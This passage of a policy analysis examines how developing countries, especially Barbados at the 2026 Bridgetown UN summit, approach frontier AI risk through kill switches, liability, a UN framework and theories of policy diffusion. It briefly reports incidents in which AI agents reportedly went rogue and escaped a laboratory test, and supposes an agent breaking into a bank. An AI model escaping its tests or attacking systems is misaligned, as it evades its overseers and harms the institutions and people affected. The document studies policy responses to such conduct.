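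The UN expected about 150 participants, some of them online. Xinhua, in its Chinese-language report, counted more than 250, from governments, technology companies, AI safety institutes, universities and civil society. Global Issues said the expected guests included ministers from Norway and Finland, a senior American diplomat and Chinese experts. France's president, Emmanuel Macron, and Microsoft's vice chair, Brad Smith, spoke by video. The published reports do not list the countries represented, so it is unclear how many other developing countries sent a minister.

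### What the Call to Action asks for

The organisers had planned for pledges and calls to action but no negotiated text. The summit produced the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) gives the fullest account of the call and of the participants' other requests.

Participants reportedly urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control, and wanted stronger institutions to manage and respond to AI risks, particularly in the Global South. The initiative was probably the Call for Control, because the Finnish minister Lulu Ranne said the summit had heeded it, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*.

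Their most specific proposal was for governments, businesses and philanthropies to work together to give every country access to a basic level of computing power, through regional pools of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most AI models. Mottley also wanted all countries to have the capacity to build and test AI themselves and to choose how they use it. The reports mention no demand that developers test their models before release. They also don't mention liability as part of the Call to Action, although Mottley discussed it at the summit.

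The only demand Xinhua attributes directly to the Call to Action is that governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Some of that money could pay for safety testing, but a government could meet the demand in full by spending only on training programmers and buying chips.

### Mottley's conditions of sale

Mottley made her strongest demands while answering questions during a public conversation with Guterres. She agreed that a frontier laboratory should be liable when its AI agent breaks into a Barbadian bank, and that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to the laboratory's models in an emergency. She called the kill switch "a condition of the sale", under which the buyer must be "capable of saying, that's it. No more".

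Mottley reasoned from Barbados's position as a customer. The country cannot inspect how a company trains a model or vote on the laws that govern the company, but it can decide whether to buy. A buyer that cannot stop using a product has given up control. Mottley also argued that only governments willing to regulate and legislate could rein in the concentration of power in AI, so she did not expect contracts to be enough.

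Larger countries wanted similar powers. In July 2026, after the incidents at OpenAI, American lawmakers sought to let their government order the rapid shutdown of AI tools that might threaten the public, according to Nationnews' *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026). Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, made a comparable appeal that September, according to Popowicz's *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation* (2026). Mottley's demand was therefore not unusual, since lawmakers in the country where most frontier laboratories are based thought their own government still needed such a power.

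A Barbadian switch could only stop people in Barbados from using the model, whereas an American order could stop the model itself. The Barbadian switch would help if a model began to give dangerous medical advice or leak government files. But like Indonesia's block on Grok, it would not stop an attacker abroad, so it would not protect the bank in the questioner's other example.

### Can a small market impose such terms?

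Barbados has little commercial leverage over AI companies. If every resident paid for a $20 monthly subscription, they would spend at most about $72 million a year. Guterres put private investment in AI infrastructure at nearly half a trillion dollars in 2025, around 7,000 times as much. A company asked to accept unusual terms could leave the Barbadian market and lose very little revenue.

Whether it would do so depends on how much the terms require the seller to give up. A right to cut off access requires little, since most customers can already cancel a service. The Barbadian government could write this right into its own contracts, and it could pass a law requiring internet providers to block a service in an emergency. Indonesia did not need xAI's permission to block Grok. Indonesia is a far larger market than Barbados, but a country's ability to block a service this way does not depend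 on its market size.

The main burden would fall on the buyer. If hospitals and ministries have come to rely on a model, switching it off could do more immediate harm than leaving it on, so a usable switch also requires a backup system. Banks in Barbados present a legal difficulty, because many belong to foreign groups and a parent company in Toronto or Port of Spain may have signed the contract for their AI tools. In that case Barbados is not the buyer, and its financial regulator would have to impose the condition on the bank.

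Liability is much harder to obtain. A laboratory would have good reason to refuse the clause or leave, because a single successful attack could cost it more than it would ever earn in Barbados. A sales contract might not help the bank, because the victim of an attack may not be the laboratory's customer. The bank would have to sue for damages, prove which system attacked it and show that the laboratory was responsible.

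That would be easiest if the laboratory's own agent had escaped from a test, as in the incidents disclosed in July. If a criminal had directed the agent, the laboratory would blame the criminal. If the attacker had downloaded an open-weight model and removed its safeguards, the bank might have trouble finding anyone worth suing. Even a victory in a Barbadian court would be worth little until an American court agreed to enforce it, since the laboratory probably has no assets on the island.

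Oil shipping is a better model than a contract. An international convention makes tanker owners liable for pollution damage up to a limit, whether or not they were negligent, and requires them to carry insurance. A port can turn away a tanker that has no insurance certificate, so a small island doesn't have to negotiate with each shipowner. A similar rule for AI would make insurance a condition of offering a powerful model anywhere in the participating countries. But the United States stayed out of the oil convention and relies on its own law, and an AI convention without the United States would leave out most frontier developers.

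### Would a joint purchasing bloc change the answer?

None of the published accounts of the summit mentions a plan to buy AI jointly, but the region has a precedent for joint buying. The small states of the Eastern Caribbean have bought medicines together since 1986 to get better prices. A bloc could similarly write one standard contract for AI that includes a cut-off right, prompt notice of serious incidents and access to test results. A company would then negotiate once instead of fifteen times, which would make the terms easier for it to accept.

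A Caribbean bloc would still be small. The 15 full members of the Caribbean Community have fewer than 20 million people in total, and more than half live in Haiti, the region's poorest country. They might win the inexpensive terms, but probably not open-ended liability. A bloc that included India, Brazil or Indonesia would have much more bargaining power, because a company that hopes to reach hundreds of millions of future customers would have more to lose by walking away.

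However large the group, its threat to stop buying is credible only if its members can turn to another company or run an open model themselves. The largest developing countries also have interests of their own. India has so far defended each nation's freedom to shape its own AI, and it might prefer to negotiate alone.

Macron's proposal at the summit comes closest to a bloc. He argued that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call to gain access to markets. By his count, 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed it. If France and its partners enforced that condition, Barbados could easily copy it, since the companies would already comply elsewhere. But the Paris Call has no clear rule on who pays for damage, so this would bring Mottley closer to her cut-off right than to compensation.

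### A framework that is neither a treaty nor a regulation

Guterres asked UN members to begin discussing a multilateral AI risk management framework and to develop it within a year. He wanted it to include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, clear safeguards and standards, basic transparency, and independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models. He also wanted it to include support so that every country could put these measures into practice.

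Each country would use the framework to build its own safety arrangements. "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation," said Amandeep Singh Gill, Guterres's technology envoy. According to EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026), Guterres accepted in his opening speech that national approaches would differ, but wanted countries to share terminology, run comparable evaluations and learn from serious incidents. He also wanted them to report near misses, which can expose a weakness before it causes harm.

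Comparable results, like those the Paris Call's signatories promised to publish, could be quite useful to a country with few specialists. Common definitions would also make Mottley's cut-off right easier to use, because a contract could refer to a recognised category of incident instead of leaving the parties to argue about what counts as an emergency.

Non-binding rules can become influential, as the Basel standards on bank capital did when many countries wrote them into national law. But banking supervisors already had power over banks, while most countries have none over frontier laboratories. This makes "independent oversight" the least settled part of the proposal. Without a treaty or regulation, an overseer could publish its findings but could not make a company open its systems or withdraw a model.

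The American government is a further obstacle because it has repeatedly rejected international controls. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reports that in September President Trump brought together leading technology executives, who signed an agreement based mainly on self-regulation. Companies that prefer those terms could ignore the UN's framework.

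Asked for the summit's main lesson, Guterres said that the evolution of AI models "cannot go faster than the capacity to control their safety". He stated the principle of pacing more directly than either of the autumn appeals had, but none of the six parts of his proposed framework would slow a developer down. A day later he took the proposal to the Security Council and said that "power on this scale cannot go unaccountable", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

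### The proposed capacity fund

Guterres has also proposed a global fund to help countries build AI capacity. At the New Delhi summit in February, he suggested a target of $3 billion. In July he said the fund was meant to provide skills, data and affordable computing power, and promised to send his recommendations to the General Assembly shortly. The fund was still a proposal in November, and the reports from Bridgetown mention no pledges to it.

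His explanation of the fund changed over those months. In Geneva he presented it as a way to stop the digital divide from becoming an AI divide, but in Bridgetown he said it would address countries' unequal ability to manage AI risks. The money could serve both purposes, but unless the fund reserves a share for testing and incident response, governments will probably spend most of it on adoption, as India and Brazil have done with their national programmes.

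A related network is more advanced. More than 20 countries had nominated centres for it by July, and by November it had 27 centres in five regions, which are meant to share knowledge and training. The network covers AI capacity in general, so its centres do not necessarily study frontier risk.

### How far the summit joined safety to access

Mottley told the summit that safety and inclusion were inseparable, because a country that cannot understand and regulate AI systems cannot protect its people. The day before, the scientific panel had partly supported this view in a brief on capacity-building. It warned that models perform far worse, and can be less safe, in many languages, including African languages and Caribbean creoles, and recommended that countries test systems in their own languages. Building local capacity to do this testing is therefore part of safety work.

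A regional pool of GPUs would help less with testing for the most dangerous capabilities, because it would not supply the biological expertise or the access to unreleased models that those tests require. It would be much more useful for testing open-weight models or building local applications.

Smith, giving the industry's view, said that AI was in some ways moving "faster than the speed of safety" but that its spread in the Global South needed to speed up. These statements conflict if the quickest way to close the gap in adoption is to give everyone the newest models, but not if poorer countries mainly adopt older, well-tested ones.

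Guterres's framework prioritized safety, with five of its six parts covering tests, standards or oversight. The Call to Action, as reported, prioritized access, since its direct demand was for investment in capacity. One of the summit's roundtables was on access, inclusion and linguistic diversity, and in its account of the main message, the Finnish ministry stressed that countries should share AI's benefits more evenly. Bridgetown brought frontier risk back to a summit hosted by a developing country, nine months after the New Delhi declaration had omitted it, but the proposals most likely to attract money were about access.

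### Barbados on the five signs

| Sign | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Signs a statement on the risks | Co-hosted the summit that issued the Call to Action; absent from all four summit texts and the launch of both 2026 appeals | Partly |
| Names the risks at home | Financial regulators' report on AI, which found no measurable systemic risk | Weak |
| Creates a responsible body | No clear evidence either way | Not established |
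| Gives it staff and money | No clear evidence either way | Not established |
| Imposes duties on developers | Mottley supports a cut-off right and liability; no known law | Not established |

The first result is a compromise. A host takes more political responsibility for a summit than a government that only adds its name, but the Call to Action was not a negotiated text with a list of signatories. A stricter reader could wait until Barbados signs the Call for Control or the Paris Call, if it has not already.

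Mottley's party won every seat in the House of Assembly in 2022 and again in February 2026, so she faces far fewer obstacles in parliament than the supporters of Brazil's AI bill do. She could start with government purchases by requiring a cut-off right in every new contract for an AI service, which would not need agreement from Washington or the UN.

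## Diplomacy, expert ideas and material stakes as explanations

Mia Mottley may have co-hosted the Bridgetown summit to win influence for a small state, to protect Barbadian banks, or because scientists had convinced her that frontier models were dangerous. Her speech would probably have sounded much the same in each case, so speeches are poor evidence for choosing between diplomacy, material stakes and expert ideas as explanations. When a government acted, whose vocabulary it adopted and what it paid for are better evidence.

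### How political scientists explain the spread of policies

The idea of epistemic diffusion owes most to the political scientist Peter Haas. In *Introduction*, which opened a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, Haas (1992) defined an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers can use. Its members must share values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards for judging evidence, and a policy aim, so a group of scientists who agree only on the facts does not qualify.

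In Haas's account, the process starts with uncertainty. Officials who can't foresee the results of their choices, particularly when success also depends on what other states do, ask specialists to interpret the problem. The specialists may tell officials where the national interest lies, or describe the issue so that officials can decide that themselves. The specialists' influence lasts if they gain positions in ministries and international secretariats.

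Haas accepted that the distribution of power between states limits what experts can achieve. One contributor to the issue, who studied economic planning after the Second World War, found that experts had reached agreement only in areas removed from political conflict. The United States and China compete over frontier AI, so it does not meet that condition.

Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, objected that later researchers had applied the concept of epistemic communities too narrowly, mostly in single case studies of scientists. The objection matters for AI because lawyers brought much of the thinking about powerful models to Brazil, and South Africa's president cited a company executive.

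*The Global Diffusion of Public Policies* (Dobbin, Simmons and Garrett, 2007) reviews four theories of why policies spread between countries. In the social construction theory, experts and international organisations define what a modern state ought to do. In the coercion theory, powerful states or lenders threaten sanctions or promise aid. In the competition theory, governments match their rivals for fear of losing investment or exports, and in the learning theory, they adopt policies that have worked for themselves or others.

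The diplomatic explanation draws on social construction and coercion. A government copies respected peers to be counted among them, or goes along with a partner that has something to offer. The material explanation is closest to learning, since a country that has suffered an attack has evidence of its own. In a later book chapter, Garrett, Dobbin and Simmons reported strong support for competition and for emulation, which is copying others without good evidence that the policy works. They thought rational learning required more information than governments usually have. They were writing about economic policies such as taxation and privatisation. Frontier risk has a much shorter record to learn from, so learning should be even harder.

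### What each explanation predicts

If diplomacy drove the change, we would expect governments to have acted after an invitation, a state visit or a turn as chair. We would also expect their wording to follow the host's and change from one summit to the next, and their spending to be low, because a signature is enough to secure a place at the summit.

If expert ideas led developing countries to take frontier risk seriously, a country's scientists or officials would have joined an international panel or testing exercise before the experts' terms, such as "loss of control" or "dangerous capabilities", appeared in documents for domestic use. The country would keep using those terms even when the next summit host dropped them, and any new money would go to specialists and tests.

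If material stakes drove the change in policy, governments should have acted after an attack, an outage or a loss of access. Central banks and cyber agencies should have moved before foreign ministries, and their documents should name the systems they wanted to protect. Serious spending should also have come earlier than under the other two explanations, because a government that fears a specific loss can compare it with the cost of prevention.

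These predictions overlap in practice, because ministers meet experts at the same summits where they sign declarations, and an incident makes an expert's warning more persuasive. The evidence for an explanation is strongest where timing, wording and spending all support it.

### Guests and hosts

Diplomacy explains the early signatures well. The UK government's notice *International AI Safety Report* (2025) lists the 30 nations that Britain invited to Bletchley. All 28 that attended signed the summit's declaration. South Africa and Barbados are not on the list, so South Africa almost certainly missed the summit because Britain had not invited it.

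India, Kenya and Indonesia also signed the later summit texts, although the subject had changed from catastrophic risk to access to AI. The texts followed the host's wording, and signing required almost nothing of the three countries.

A government's record as host is better evidence of its own preferences, because the host drafts the text. When Brazil, South Africa and India hosted the G20, BRICS or the AI summit, all three mainly promoted access and development. They needed other members' agreement, but none is known to have pushed unsuccessfully for stronger language on frontier risk. The exception is Mottley, who co-hosted with the UN.

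A government that accepts strong language about frontier risk at summits abroad but omits it when hosting its own probably cares more about being included in the talks than about the risk. Coercion explains less, because Kenya and South Africa signed the Call for Control even though the United States opposed international controls in 2026.

### The International AI Safety Report and its advisers

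The most formal channel for expert ideas was the scientific report that governments commissioned at Bletchley. Its second edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), drew on more than 100 experts, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. According to the British notice, the nominees were to "share and promote the findings" at home.

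Five of the seven countries had a nominee in July 2025. Kenya chose Mary Kerema, a deputy director in its ICT ministry, and Nigeria chose Olubunmi Ajala, a technical adviser to the communications minister. India and Brazil chose computer science professors, Balaraman Ravindran and André de Carvalho. Indonesia chose Hammam Riza, president of KORIKA, which brings together AI researchers and industry. South Africa and Barbados had no seat, because only countries invited to Bletchley could nominate someone.

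Haas and his colleagues tested their theory partly by comparing countries where experts were active with countries where they were not. The same comparison does not support the panel as an explanation. Of the five countries with a nominee, only Kenya supported the Call for Control at its launch. Of the two without one, South Africa signed the Call and Barbados co-hosted a safety summit. Seven cases are too few for a statistical conclusion, but they show that a seat on the panel was neither necessary nor sufficient for a country to take frontier risk seriously.

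Domestic documents give the theory more support in India. Ravindran chaired the committee behind the 2025 governance guidelines, which added loss of control to India's official list of risks ten months after the first edition of the safety report had covered it. As the theory predicts, expert contact came before the official use of the term. But Ravindran may not have been the cause. The government may have given both jobs to its best-known specialist in responsible AI, and anyone on the committee could have read the report.

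Nigeria's nominee worked directly for the responsible minister, but no similar phrase is known to have entered Nigerian policy. Access to a minister evidently mattered less than having a document to write, which Ravindran had as leader of the drafting group.

The panel's limited role also makes strong influence unlikely. For the 2026 edition, its members gave "technical feedback only", the independent writers had full discretion over the content, and the report recommends no specific policies. These rules protect the report's credibility, but they also mean that it gives ministers a careful account of the danger without a draft law.

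The contributors don't form an epistemic community in Haas's sense either. The senior advisers include Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned that AI could wipe out humanity, and Arvind Narayanan, who has argued that it is a normal technology whose effects will take decades to unfold. The contributors can agree on a summary of the evidence without sharing beliefs about where AI is heading or what governments should do. The staff of the safety institutes are closer to Haas's definition because they share testing methods and a practical aim. Of the seven countries, only Kenya has taken part in the institutes' joint tests.

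The foreword by India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, shows why vocabulary alone is unreliable evidence. He praised "if-then" commitments, under which a developer promises a particular safeguard if its model reaches a particular capability. He used the experts' terms in their publication, but the summit declaration that India presented the same month did not, as the diplomatic explanation would predict.

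The UN's scientific panel reaches more countries. The Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence's *Preliminary Report* (2026) lists members from countries including Brazil, Nigeria, Mexico, Chile, Uganda, Burkina Faso, Senegal and Saint Kitts and Nevis. Some panel members also worked on the safety report. Yoshua Bengio leads the report and co-chairs the panel, and Brazil's Teresa Ludermir, a panel member, advised the report's team.

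But a panel member's nationality does not show that they have ties to that country's government. Rita Orji of Nigeria works at a Canadian university, and Adji Bousso Dieng of Senegal works at an American one. Nigeria's vice-president made his remark about paranoia roughly two months after the panel's preliminary report.

### The New Delhi research network and its funders

Researchers in developing countries also formed their own network. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South* (2026) records the launch of the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI in New Delhi on 20 February 2026. Its founders are Digital Futures Lab and the Centre for Responsible AI at IIT Madras, both in India, ITS Rio in Brazil, the Global Center on AI Governance and the International Innovation Corps. Ravindran heads the Madras centre, and Digital Futures Lab was an outside reviewer of the safety report, so the network's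 founders knew the frontier agenda well.

They chose other subjects. The network announced five main projects for its first year:

- tests of how well models work in different languages;
- a classification of gender-related harms, for use in incident reports;
- guidelines for governments that buy AI;
- better evaluation methods, starting with effects on labour markets;
- an assessment of AI tools for doctors and other health workers.

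None of them is about large cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of control. Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation gave an example of what the network hopes to catch. The local expression for "waters have broken" can come out in English as "thrown away water", so a health chatbot might fail to recognise that a woman is in labour. This translation failure could kill someone, and a laboratory in California would be unlikely to notice it, but it is not a frontier risk.

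Abhishek Singh, who leads India's AI mission, credited Bengio's report with identifying the risks of frontier models, but said that "just identifying the risk is not sufficient" and raised the lack of tests in India's 22 official languages. The methods of AI safety, such as benchmarks, evaluations and incident reports, had spread further than the belief that frontier models might cause a catastrophe. Haas's theory treats shared beliefs about causes as essential, so by that standard expert ideas had spread only partly at best.

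Officials were also involved before the launch. Months earlier, Singh said, his team had begun discussing the idea with Urvashi Aneja, the founder of Digital Futures Lab. The government may therefore have influenced the researchers' agenda as much as the researchers influenced the government. The project on purchasing could still affect policy, because Aneja sees public contracts as a way for developing countries to shape the market. Mottley made a similar argument in Bridgetown nine months later, though no published evidence connects her argument to Aneja's.

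Much of the money for this research comes from rich countries and technology companies. Google gave IIT Madras $1 million to set up the centre that Ravindran heads. Canada's development research agency and the British Foreign Office fund the AI safety hub at the University of Cape Town. At the New Delhi launch, Microsoft promised investment in infrastructure and shared data.

Sceptics could suspect that foreign donors imported a rich-country fear of catastrophe, or that companies steered researchers towards language coverage, which also helps the companies sell products in new markets. The network's list of projects fits the second suspicion better but doesn't prove it, because researchers in countries with dozens of languages have good reasons of their own to study those languages.

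Some safety specialists have adapted their argument to development goals by claiming that safety helps adoption. Wiaterek and colleagues, who work for safety and governance groups, cite the Bataan nuclear plant in the Philippines, which cost more than $2 billion and never operated. They contrast it with the International Atomic Energy Agency's approach, which includes safety in its help for new nuclear programmes. A minister can accept this argument without believing that AI might escape human control.

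Governments were also hearing expert advice to embrace AI. In August 2026, seven weeks before the Call for Control, the World Bank's chief economist, Indermit Gill, said that AI had thrown developing economies a lifeline "and they should seize it". Asharq Al-Awsat's *World Bank Calls on Developing Countries to Embrace AI for Better Governance* (2026) also quotes him as saying that they did not need large models or big data centres to benefit. The World Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026) suggests that AI could bring a century's progress in a decade if governments act quickly.

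The World Bank lends money and works with finance ministries across the developing world, while AI safety researchers have no comparable institution. If ideas spread through institutions, as Haas argued, development economists should have had more influence on budgets than people who study loss of control. The spending plans of India and Brazil are consistent with that. The spread of expert ideas may therefore help explain why the development framing survived, as well as why some governments began to question it.

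### Vulnerability to cyberattacks

Developing countries' clearest stake in frontier risk is in cybersecurity. High-income economies have 500 incident response teams and low-income economies have six, according to World Development Report 2026 figures cited by Global Issues. With roughly 87 high-income and 25 low-income economies, that averages nearly six teams for each rich economy and one for every four poor ones.

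MEA Tech Watch reports that countries such as India and Mexico spend about $1 per person a year on cybersecurity, compared with $30 in the United States and Canada. It also cites an estimate that a developing country could raise GDP per person by 1.5% if it moved from the quarter of countries with the most cyber incidents to the quarter with the fewest. Some of that difference may arise because richer governments can afford better defences and so have fewer incidents.

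These figures measure weak defences more than exposure. Criminals have less to attack in a very poor country with few online services. India and Kenya may be in a worse position, because hundreds of millions of people there use digital payments or public services while protection remains weak.

The lists of early signatories give little support to the idea that vulnerability drove governments to support frontier rules, since the countries that had suffered most should then have been among the first to sign. Costa Rica suffered a costly ransomware attack in 2022 but was not on the launch list of the Call for Control, as published by the President of the Republic of Finland. The World Bank's *Trust by Design* (2026) names Bhutan, Bangladesh, Sierra Leone and the Kyrgyz Republic as having established national response teams. Of these four, only Sierra Leone was among the first signatories of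 the Paris Call, and none was on the Call for Control's launch list.

Material stakes are easier to see in the work of specialist agencies. India's central bank proposed defences for financial firms, Nigeria requires organisations to report attacks, and Indonesia's cyber agency is helping to prepare rules on attacks by AI agents. If material stakes explain policy, these are the kinds of bodies we would expect to act. In India and Nigeria, though, their work did not lead the head of government to support the 2026 appeals.

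The five signs may also understate this kind of response, because a country could do a lot to protect itself from AI-assisted attacks without calling it AI safety. India spends about $1 per person on cybersecurity, or $1.4 billion a year, and has set aside about $2.5 million over five years for the safety part of its AI mission. The comparison is rough, since the cybersecurity figure presumably includes private spending and covers ordinary crime.

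### Access to foreign models and threats to jobs

In June 2026 the danger of depending on foreign models became more concrete. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, by Winter-Levy and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment (2026), describes how Anthropic announced access to its most advanced model, Mythos, for governments and institutions in 15 partner countries. Less than two weeks later, the American government ordered the company to cut off all foreign access to Mythos and to Fable, a more limited public version. The government also barred OpenAI from publicly releasing GPT-5.6. It later lifted both restrictions.

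Several developing countries talked more about technological independence in the following months. Brazil announced new investment in computing, and India's foreign minister and Indonesia's communications minister defended national choice. The timing fits the material explanation, although all three governments had held similar views before June.

However, losing access gives a government a reason to build or buy an alternative, not to test models for dangerous capabilities. Winter-Levy and co-authors argue that a country's best strategy depends on how fast the frontier moves and on the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and cheap or open alternatives. If the gap is small, a Brazilian hospital can switch to an open model. If it is large, the United States has more reason to restrict access, and countries that control an essential part of the supply chain, as few developing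 countries do, are better placed to keep their access.

Dependence may also build up quickly. According to the World Bank, steam engines took about 80 years to reach lower-income countries and the internet took about 20. ChatGPT spread within months, which leaves governments little time to prepare alternatives before schools and offices rely on a foreign service. The World Bank warns against relying on a single supplier.

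On average, the threat to jobs gives developing countries less reason than high-income ones to want slower AI progress. The World Bank estimates that generative AI puts 4.5% of jobs in low- and middle-income countries at risk of automation, compared with 14.2% in high-income ones. Some places have much more to lose, such as Indian cities that depend on software services and call centres. But governments usually respond to job losses with training or income support, so even a country with many exposed workers would not necessarily support frontier AI testing.

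Developing countries have several material stakes in AI, and these lead to different policies. Fear of cyberattacks can increase support for frontier safety, while fear of losing access to AI mostly increases support for national models, and fear of unemployment increases support for worker training.

### South Africa as a test case

South Africa is the best test of the three explanations because President Cyril Ramaphosa spoke about frontier risk at BRICS and signed the Call for Control less than a year after the country hosted a G20 summit focused on access to AI.

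Diplomacy explains Ramaphosa's signing of the Call better than it explains his speech at BRICS eight days earlier. Signing placed him beside European, Canadian and Australian leaders, and he gave up almost nothing by doing it. But he had already made his main argument at BRICS, where the host preferred to emphasise opportunity and he had little obvious status to gain. His year chairing the G20 had produced no comparable proposal, although diplomacy should have had its strongest effect then.

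Material stakes do not explain the timing well. The ransomware attack on South Africa's public laboratories came in June 2024, more than two years before the speech, and neither the policy framework published that August nor the G20 declaration included frontier rules in response. The central bank and cyber agencies did not visibly lead the change either. The incidents at American laboratories that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 came much closer to the speech, and South Africa's UN ambassador referred to rogue behaviour by AI systems. But South Africa had suffered no known loss in those incidents, and they mattered to it as evidence that the experts' warnings might be right.

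Expert ideas best explain the content. Ramaphosa cited Dario Amodei of Anthropic and asked for the kinds of measures that safety specialists recommend. The draft AI policy had already included an isolated expert idea in April, in its passage on unpredictable foundation models. The July disclosures and the Call came later, so neither could have been its source.

The April passage is weaker evidence than it looks. The draft's invented references suggest that someone used a language model to help write it, so the passage may reflect the model's training data more than anything officials had learnt from scientists.

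South Africa's route also differs from the one Haas described. The country had no nominee on the safety report's panel, and no expert network is known to have gained a lasting position in its government. Its president seems to have taken up a public warning from Amodei, a company executive. Cross's broader view of expertise could include this case, but Amodei has a commercial interest that an atmospheric chemist studying the ozone layer did not.

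Expert ideas therefore best explain what Ramaphosa said, and diplomacy helps explain why he could sign so easily. Evidence that an early draft of the Call was sent to Pretoria before 13 September would considerably strengthen the case for diplomacy. Evidence that the central bank gave a briefing on AI-assisted attacks would do the same for material stakes.

### Domestic politics, sovereignty, opinion and relabelling

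Domestic politics explains what happened after leaders signed better than it explains why they signed. Ruto and Ramaphosa could sign an appeal without a vote or a budget, and there is no public record of voters, unions or business groups pressing them to do so. Laws and institutes, however, require action by ministers and legislators. Brazil's AI bill ran into procedural delays during an election year, and in South Africa a minister from outside Ramaphosa's party controls the redraft of the AI policy. Such obstacles help explain why presidents moved faster than their governments.

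Competition for investment has a similar effect. Indonesia promised technology companies predictable rules while it sought their data centres, and a government that is alone in imposing duties on developers may fear losing projects to a neighbour. Garrett and colleagues found strong support for this mechanism in economic policy. It is a plausible reason for the lack of duties on frontier developers, but most of these governments also lack people who could enforce them.

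Digital sovereignty is a good explanation of why India and Brazil put far more money into computing power and national models than into safety. It is less useful for predicting which countries would sign in 2026, because Kenya and South Africa also want to reduce their dependence on foreign technology. A leader can want both a national model and international tests, as Ramaphosa did.

Public opinion probably had little effect. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 80% of Indonesians thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans and 36% of Dutch people. Such online surveys overrepresent educated city dwellers in poorer countries, but Wiaterek and colleagues also describe public trust in AI across developing countries as high. This enthusiasm may have made restraint less attractive to the Indonesian government, but public opinion can't explain which governments signed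 the Call. The Dutch government signed and the American government did not, even though their publics held similar views.

Computing's *Cyber fraud and geopolitics reshaping global threat landscape, warns WEF* reports that almost a third of respondents to a 2026 World Economic Forum survey of organisations had low confidence in their country's ability to handle a major cyber incident, up from a quarter a year earlier. Confidence was high in the Middle East and North Africa and particularly low in Latin America and the Caribbean. Yet Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates supported the Call at its launch and no Latin American or Caribbean leader did, so low confidence in national cyber defences was evidently a poor predictor of support.

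Relabelling is the most serious rival explanation of domestic policy. Much of what governments fund as AI safety would have fitted their older programmes on bias, privacy or languages. India's institute is the clearest example, and most of the New Delhi network's projects could have existed without any concern about frontier models. But relabelling can't account for small but substantive changes such as Kenyan researchers writing tests for criminal misuse of AI agents and Indian officials adding loss of control to a national list of risks.

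### The seven countries compared

The table combines the results for the five signs and adds the explanation that best fits each record. Different actions by the same country can have different explanations.

| Country | Signs a statement | Names risks at home | Responsible body | Staff and money | Duties on developers | Best-fitting explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | Yes, until 2024 | Partly | Partly | Weak | No | Diplomacy for the summits; expert ideas for the guidelines |
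| Brazil | Once | Weak | No | Weak | Not yet | Expert ideas, mainly through rights lawyers |
| Kenya | Yes | Weak | Partly | Weak | None found | Diplomacy and expert ideas together |
| Indonesia | Yes, until 2024 | Weak | No | None found | No | Diplomacy for the signatures; material stakes for planned rules on agents |
| South Africa | Yes, since 2026 | Weak | No | None found | No | Expert ideas, with diplomacy for the signature |
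| Nigeria | Yes, until 2024 | Weak | No | None found | No | Diplomacy |
| Barbados | Partly | Weak | Not established | Not established | Not established | Diplomacy, with fear of future losses |

Diplomacy appears in every row except Brazil's, partly because signatures are the most common sign and diplomacy is the explanation that most directly predicts them. If several of these countries had working test teams or binding duties, the last column would probably look different. The column is least certain for Barbados and Nigeria. Mottley spoke of attacks on banks, so material concern may have mattered more to her than the table shows, and Nigeria never explained its signatures in detail.

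Brazil's entry covers its bill. None of the three explanations accounts well for Lula's remark about a monster.

### Causes that can't be told apart

Britain's invitation to Bletchley exposed countries to both diplomacy and expert influence. The countries that attended signed the summit's declaration and later received seats on the safety report's panel. Because Britain offered both to the same group, nobody can compare invited countries that received expert advice with invited countries that did not.

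Diplomacy, expert ideas and material stakes are even harder to separate in Kenya. Philip Thigo's office combines diplomacy with technical work, and the country depends unusually heavily on mobile payments. When Ruto signed the Call, he gained standing abroad, followed a position his specialists had supported and asked for help with a danger to Kenyan customers, and any one of these motives would have led him to sign.

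The laboratory incidents, the executives' warnings and the launch of the Call for Control all happened within about three months in 2026, so comparing countries can show which governments responded but not which of these events prompted them.

Some leaders also combine the motives in a single argument. allAfrica reported that António Guterres, speaking in Bridgetown, described AI as driving "the biggest transfer of power in the history of humankind". A government that accepts this view has diplomatic, economic and safety reasons to want a say over frontier models, and may not distinguish between them. Cabinet papers and the dates of private briefings could show which concern came first, but governments have not published them.
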